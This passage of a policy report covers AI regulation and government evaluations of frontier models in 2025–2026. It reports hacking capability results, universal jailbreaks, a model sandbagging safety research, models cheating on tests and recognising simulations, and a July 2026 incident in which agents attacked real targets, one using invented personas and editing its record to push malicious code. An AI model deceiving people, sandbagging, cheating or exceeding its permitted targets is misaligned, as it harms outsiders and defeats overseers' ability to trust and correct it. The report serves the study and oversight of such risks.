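California was the most likely place for an early case because Europe's powers are new, South Korea is in its grace period and New York's act has not taken effect. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's second complaint, made in September, alleging that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which is the kind of breach the law was written to address.

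California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when the company's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

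An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint's first page names two statutes, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares. Florida had already used similar general laws against OpenAI in a suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A breach of SB 53 could still be relevant to the California case, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful"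 practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 may be poorly suited to these incidents. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but that means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face was nowhere near either threshold. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can trigger a report without hurting anyone, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. On this reading, OpenAI could have lost control of its agents 80 times without having to report most of the incidents. New York copied these definitions, so its shorter reporting deadline would not have helped.

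The older laws apply more broadly but carry smaller fines, of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities could together owe up to $400,000. Californian courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for every customer misled, which could make the total much larger. Bonta also wants an order forcing OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which is a more serious threat to a company of its size.

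Bonta alleges in part that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control but did not do so. No court has ruled on this claim. If a court agrees, companies could be penalized for breaking public safety promises, possibly including those made at summits, even where no AI statute requires those promises. Companies would then have good reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vaguer.

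## What government evaluations found in 2025 and 2026

The joint reports of 2024 each covered one new model. Most public findings since then have come from Britain. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, and in 2026 the institute published a series of results on hacking.

### Two years of results

The Trends Report mostly tracks the best score any model had reached by each date, without naming models or developers. UK AISI usually ran each task ten times per model.

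AI models' scores on hacking tasks rose at every level of difficulty. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model able to complete an expert-level task, which normally requires more than ten years' experience. Models still struggled with long attacks. Of the first three flags on a simulated nine-flag network, they were getting better at capturing the easiest but seldom captured the other two.

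The software around the model made a large difference to its results. After UK AISI spent two weeks tuning an agent on practice tasks, the same model scored nearly ten percentage points higher. The tuned agent could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text an untuned one needed.

UK AISI used more than 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology. Human experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models beat the biology experts "by up to 60%" in relative terms, or a score of about 61%. On questions about failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%.

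Some newer tests are closer to laboratory work than these questions are. In one, models write a protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), and an AI grader marks it out of ten. A mark below five means something essential is missing. UK AISI validated the marks by checking some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

UK AISI also ran an uplift study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with the model.

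Carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one, but the institute reported that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates, and the heavier users may also have been more persistent, which could explain their success. Models could find the sequences needed for a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) in online databases, but they still had trouble designing one from start to finish.

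UK AISI found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request) for every system whose safeguards it tested, but the effort required varied widely. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on one system's safeguards against biological misuse. For a system released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

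That is a real improvement, but it was measured on only two systems, in one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on other recent models. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation). Building a better model does not seem to improve its safeguards unless the company also works on them.

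The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a system may also be a poor guide to how well it will be protected in the future. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The institute's findings on political influence were more reassuring. It surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, people who used a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the internet. But larger models were better at changing people's minds, and the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

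### From single challenges to whole networks

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill, such as finding the weakness in a website. An attack on a company requires dozens of steps across many computers, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. A cyber range simulates the whole network, so an evaluator can see how far a model gets on its own.

UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates the network of a small company with weak defences. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. UK AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

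Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

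Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which concerns the systems that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial machinery.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in three of ten attempts. UK AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished that range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six could easily be chance, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time with so few attempts. Completing Cooling Tower was new, though. The institute warned that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model. A company that submits one version for testing and releases another may therefore release a more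 dangerous model than the one the institute tested.

Both ranges were easy targets because no one was defending the networks and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it was inside.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. The lack of a catastrophe is fairly weak evidence either way, because a capable model may have good safeguards and attackers need time to learn to use a new tool.

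### How fast the tasks are getting longer

UK AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured as the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of its hacking challenges and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, allowing 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

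If this length doubles at a steady rate, it follows the formula

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

where L₀ is the length at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time in months.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth gives 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, at the earlier estimate and 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes, at the later one.

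The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months held up reasonably well when UK AISI checked it. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, which measures software tasks more generally, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then well exceeded the trend. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. But in May 2026, less than eight months after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 had done so on five of them.

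Six tasks are too few to give either model a precise score, and UK AISI's longest task takes a person only 12 hours. The institute could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had kept the token limit low to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate how long a task they could complete.

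### The hardened network

UK AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for defending computer networks, reviewed the design. The simulated company follows many recommended security practices, and the designers did not deliberately add a way to break in.

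On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

| Range | Simulated target | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weak defences | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
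| | | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial systems, weak defences | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company with strong defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. The sample is small, but the 95% Wilson interval for the model's success rate starts at about 76%. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who now leads the institute, wrote that it had "expected this range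 to hold for a lot longer".

The results support OpenAI's own judgement that both models meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework. This is roughly how the Seoul commitments were meant to work. But UK AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, whereas OpenAI has released them with safeguards on. The danger to the public therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, which this test did not measure.

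### Chinese open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards cheaply and run it where the developer cannot see it. The developer also cannot fix flaws discovered later in those copies. Governments therefore want to know how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

CAISI assessed several DeepSeek models in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST also lists its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. Z.ai had no published safety framework, which makes outside tests of its models especially useful. CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models.

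Evaluators measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of an open model and that of the closed model it matches. In July 2026 UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Trends Report, using outside data on general ability, had put the gap at four to eight months.

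If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, an open model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the best closed model can, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. The lag also limits how long safeguards on closed models are effective, because an attacker can switch to an open model once it catches up. The Trends Report describes the lag as a period in which defenders can prepare, so a shorter lag leaves them less time to fix their systems.

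CAISI's comparisons may serve trade policy as well as security. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and when its first DeepSeek assessment came out, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre also publishes little about American models, though a buyer choosing between an American and a Chinese model would want to see results for both.

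CAISI's scores are probably sound. UK AISI also found the Chinese models to be behind, and Britain has much less commercial interest in that conclusion. The weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests. The missing findings on propaganda and censorship, which Representative Khanna complained about, also make it less likely that CAISI is simply looking for ways to discredit Chinese models. It is more reasonable to suspect bias in what CAISI chooses to test and publish, and publishing comparable reports on American models would do most to address that suspicion.

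### What models choose to do

In the hacking tests, UK AISI told the models to attack. Its propensity evaluations measure what they do without such an instruction.

One worry is sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. For the Trends Report, UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests. The search found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, though a few models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. The institute had already shown that models can sandbag when told to, and it acknowledged that its monitor could miss subtle cases.

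In November 2025, UK AISI published its examination of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, for signs that they might act against their developers' intentions. In April 2026, the institute updated its methods for testing whether recent frontier models would sabotage AI safety research. Companies increasingly use models for this research, so a model that quietly did it badly could weaken the checks on later models.

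OpenAI, rather than a government, found a problem of this kind in its own model that November. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. The finding shows that UK AISI had been right to look for the problem.

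UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's own hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. The institute then built a simulation to measure how often OpenAI's models would do something similar, and used it to test GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release.

The simulation put a model in a difficult hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models simulated the tools and everything outside the exercise, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its permitted targets and tried to insert malicious code into an outside software project in 29% of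 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%. GPT-5.5 never did, although the institute ran it on fewer scenarios.

Ten of the 100 scenarios were those that had most often provoked attacks from GPT-6 Astra in early testing, which could have made it look worse than the older models. The effect is probably small. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs on those ten scenarios, and excluding them would lower its overall attack rate only to about 27%, assuming every scenario was run five times.

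When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks on the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on the ten original scenarios, while the older models never asked. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs.

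OpenAI reported that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This is consistent with UK AISI's finding, because a model may follow rules better in general and still do worse in one kind of situation. UK AISI tested a situation in which the permitted methods had failed and a forbidden one seemed available. It had also turned off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Souly and colleagues thought the model might have carried out some of the attacks because it recognised the simulation, but they still found its behaviour concerning.

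### What changed as a result

The clearest effect of government testing is that companies have fixed specific flaws. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

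Anthropic made a similar disclosure that month about its work with both institutes. Their testers had found several ways around the filters that protect Claude. One was a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one weakness.

These cases are good evidence that the tests were useful, since an institute found a specific problem and the company then made a specific change. The institutes' share of the credit for the wider improvement in biological safeguards is less clear. UK AISI attributes that improvement to extra layers of protection at several companies and a greater effort to find and fix jailbreaks. Its testing was part of that effort, but the companies also had their own testers.

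Test results also reach people who defend computer networks. UK AISI shares its measurements of models' hacking ability with public bodies such as the NCSC, which advises businesses. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Using the results this way does not require the developer's cooperation after testing, but it leaves everyone else to deal with the risk.

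Releases that a government evaluation delayed or altered are much harder to find. The best candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tested before release and found to have a worrying tendency. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that it would limit access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, initially to a group of testers. But OpenAI linked its stronger precautions to what it had learned from the July attack on Hugging Face, and did not cite UK AISI's result as the reason for the limits. The government test may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that it did.

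GPT-6.2 Astra is a weaker example of a government test influencing a company's decision. UK AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. The public learned the results on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. By then OpenAI had itself rated the model "Critical", so the British test confirmed a decision the company had already made.

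No company is publicly known to have postponed a launch because of a government institute's findings, though some may have done so privately. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are not an example, since CAISI's results apparently had little to do with them. The known fixes cost companies relatively little, and OpenAI's took a day, but postponing a launch could cost far more.

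## How far the test results can be relied on

In 2026 the institutes published a good deal of evidence on how their own test results can be wrong. Some errors make a model look weaker than it is, while others make it look more capable or better behaved.

### Computing budgets

An agent works by producing text, and the evaluator has to stop it at some point, usually after a fixed number of tokens. Around the start of July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how scores changed as the institute raised that limit in steps.

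Scores on the institute's hacking tasks kept rising as models used more tokens. About 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of those took up to 50 million. On public software engineering tests, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On a health benchmark, though, every model levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

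A low token limit first hides models' ability to do the hardest tasks, because the number of tokens a task requires grows with the time it would take a person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects estimates of the longest hacking tasks the best models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An increase that large would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

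UK AISI now tests models at several limits and checks whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. This takes a lot of compute. A related technical paper, *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, describes a full evaluation of five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion in total. It also reports that a statistical analysis of just 20 runs, each capped at 1 million tokens, could distinguish one generation of models from the next. But it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, which is usually what an evaluator testing for dangerous abilities wants to know.

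### Ten attempts are not ten coin tosses

An evaluator can also spend the budget on several separate attempts. If a model has a chance p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

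That figure assumes every task is equally hard for the model. If the model instead has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is still 10% per attempt, but it will solve only about 45% of the tasks in ten attempts. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, it will still have solved only 10% after ten attempts. An evaluator who knows only the average cannot tell these cases apart.

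Attempts at the same task also tend to fail for the same reason, such as a missing tool, a mistake in the instructions or a token limit that is too low. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between runs. If a task usually takes 20 million tokens, ten attempts limited to 2 million each will therefore probably all fail, even though the total is the same.

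One attempt at a test can also help later ones. In a UK AISI test in July 2026, one agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them.

NIST's AI 800-3 argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators state their assumptions by explicitly adopting a statistical model for analysing the results. For example, an AI model might attempt 40 tasks ten times each and succeed 45% of the time. If all 400 attempts are independent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If every attempt at a task gives the same result, there are effectively only 40 observations and the margin is about 15 points. Most real tests fall somewhere in between. In 2025, UK AISI released HiBayES, software that accounts for the grouping of attempts by task.

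### Cheating

A success can also mislead, because a model that returns the flag may have found it in a way that required no hacking skill. UK AISI calls it cheating when a model reaches its goal by going outside the scope of the task or breaking the rules, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reported that every model the institute had checked for this had tried to cheat in its hacking tests. Some searched the internet for a solution. Others probed the software that ran the test or attacked computers that were not the target. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each:

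| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

That comes to about 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. More capable models did not cheat more often, and UK AISI suspects that a developer's training methods matter more than raw ability.

These rates count attempts to cheat, so they do not mean that 11% of the institute's scores were false. UK AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that reads the full record of each run. The monitor misses some cases, so the rates are minimums. Staff also read transcripts before publishing a capability result, to check that cheating has not inflated it. To the best of the institute's knowledge, no published score has been inflated by undetected cheating. That assurance depends on how well the reviewers recognise cheating, and UK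 AISI did not say how much its review had changed any particular score.

CAISI searched the logs of its past agent tests and found successful cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two kinds: models that had obtained a solution, and models that had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task properly. An AI tool flagged the cases, and CAISI staff confirmed each successful one. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have counted the successful cheating as real passes.

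Evaluators seem to have no easy substitute for reading the transcripts. When UK AISI asked models about their actions, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Reading transcripts can also reveal that a score is too low. In one UK AISI case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty use of tools. But one transcript can run to dozens of pages, so an evaluator with a week before launch cannot read many. UK AISI released a free tool, Transect, in October 2026 to help people find the parts worth checking.

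### Models that recognise a test

Even a careful reader of transcripts cannot tell what a model would have done if it had not suspected a test. A model may attack more freely than it would in real life because it believes its targets are fake, or behave better than usual because it realises someone is checking its conduct.

Hiding a test from the model being tested is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and took steps to conceal from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

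Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, measured how often eight models correctly stated, during simulated hacking exercises, that the results of their actions were fabricated. GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other six in under 10%. This makes UK AISI's September comparison of the two OpenAI models harder to interpret, since GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more often partly because it knew the exercise was not real.

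Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in simulations seriously. Models sometimes say that they are in a simulation when they are not. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal use of models, and Mythos 5 made the same mistake about a real person.

Recognising a test of conduct is different from recognising a simulation. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it correctly identified a test of its conduct 45% of the time. Failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not noticed it, though the question itself may have prompted some of the correct answers.

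Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect, because a model that fails on purpose can produce the same transcript as one that can't do the task. UK AISI searched its past tests and found no model openly planning to do badly. The institute also compared ten detection methods in December 2025. The clearest public case is still GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research, which OpenAI measured by describing matched tasks in two ways. That method would miss a model that held back on both versions, because the scores would match.

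### From test scores to real harm

Even an accurate score measures only what a model does on a task, but a government wants to know what people could do with the model. Uplift studies address this more directly by comparing people working with and without a model.

The results so far depend heavily on the task. In UK AISI's study, a model made novices much more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from a model made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The two findings are compatible, because a novice with good instructions can still contaminate a sample.

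However, "no significant difference" is only weak evidence that the model had no effect. Suppose the trial had two equal groups and one person in twenty could finish the tasks without a model. The model would have to raise that share to about one in five for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The trial could easily have missed a doubling, which would matter a great deal to a government worried about biological weapons.

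The trial also used models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Recruiting participants and training them in laboratory work takes months, so uplift studies will nearly always cover models that developers have since replaced.

Anyone designing an uplift study must decide who takes part, how much practice participants get with the model, what the comparison group may use, and which harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one. Each choice can change the result. CAISI's draft guidance on such studies, NIST SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST, so evaluators will have no final American standard for these choices until at least then.

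### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's tests have also put outsiders at risk. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier.

AISI had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It found that in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

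In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert.

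No model broke out of its test environment. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain their behaviour.

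UK AISI had already had a warning from an earlier hacking test, described in the cheating report published a week earlier. The institute had accidentally made the test impossible, and the model responded by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI then protected those systems better but still allowed internet access in its hacking tests. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models became more capable.

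Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. During the incident, the model had described the maintainer as simulated. They took a summary of its work from just before the attack, added up to 16 statements making clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With all 16 statements, it continued the attack or prepared for one in all 25 runs. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

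Yet when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, about four of the added statements were usually enough for it to answer that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. So its answers were a poor guide to its conduct. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap, though its size depended on the wording of the question.

The researchers also asked the models whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. Mythos 5 often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task, but they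 could not confirm this without access to details of the training.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
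| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs. A tight limit can prevent a test from revealing bad behaviour as well as ability.

Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The company published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside the institute's on 23 October. The two organisations had shared transcripts and findings, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether newer Claude models did better because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. UK AISI's data cannot show which explanation is right, since the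 models that attacked least were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Testing the newer models in scenarios they do not recognise as tests would help to settle the question.

Tests outside government have this problem too. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in these tests that it had no internet access, but it did have access, by mistake.

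UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, when its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described the changes. The institute had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed its test design. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, UK AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. It shared the incident transcripts with METR for independent review. CAISI has since published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

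These changes were clearly necessary, but they make the test less realistic. The agent can't use the internet freely, as a real attacker could, so its failure in the safer test is slightly weaker evidence than before that it couldn't carry out a real attack. UK AISI hopes finer controls will preserve most of the realism.

### What a result can support

If a model passes a test and reviewers find no cheating, that is firm evidence that it has the ability tested. A failure is still weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, even after all these remedies.

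Behavioural tests also struggle to prove that a model will not do something, as the two zeros in the table show. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. A score of zero does not rule out rare behaviour either. A model that attacks in one run out of 200 has about a 22% chance of making no attacks in 300 independent tests, yet it would attack about 5,000 times in a million similar runs in ordinary use.

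In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for showing that a model lacks offensive hacking ability, as one part of a wider case that the model is safe. The argument has to rule out each way the tests could have missed that ability, which is difficult but possible for a weak model. Developers of the strongest models can no longer make this argument, because their models have succeeded at the hacking tests. They have to argue instead that safeguards will contain the ability, but a tester's failure to break a safeguard shows only that the attacks they tried did not work.

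An institute can therefore report whether a particular version of a model completed certain tasks with a stated budget, set of tools and safeguards. A company can take a precaution based on such a finding, as OpenAI did when it rated its Astra models "Critical" for hacking. An official asked to certify the same models as safe would have to vouch for their safety under every budget, tool and attack that nobody had tried.

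## American pre-release review and the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, April to August 2026

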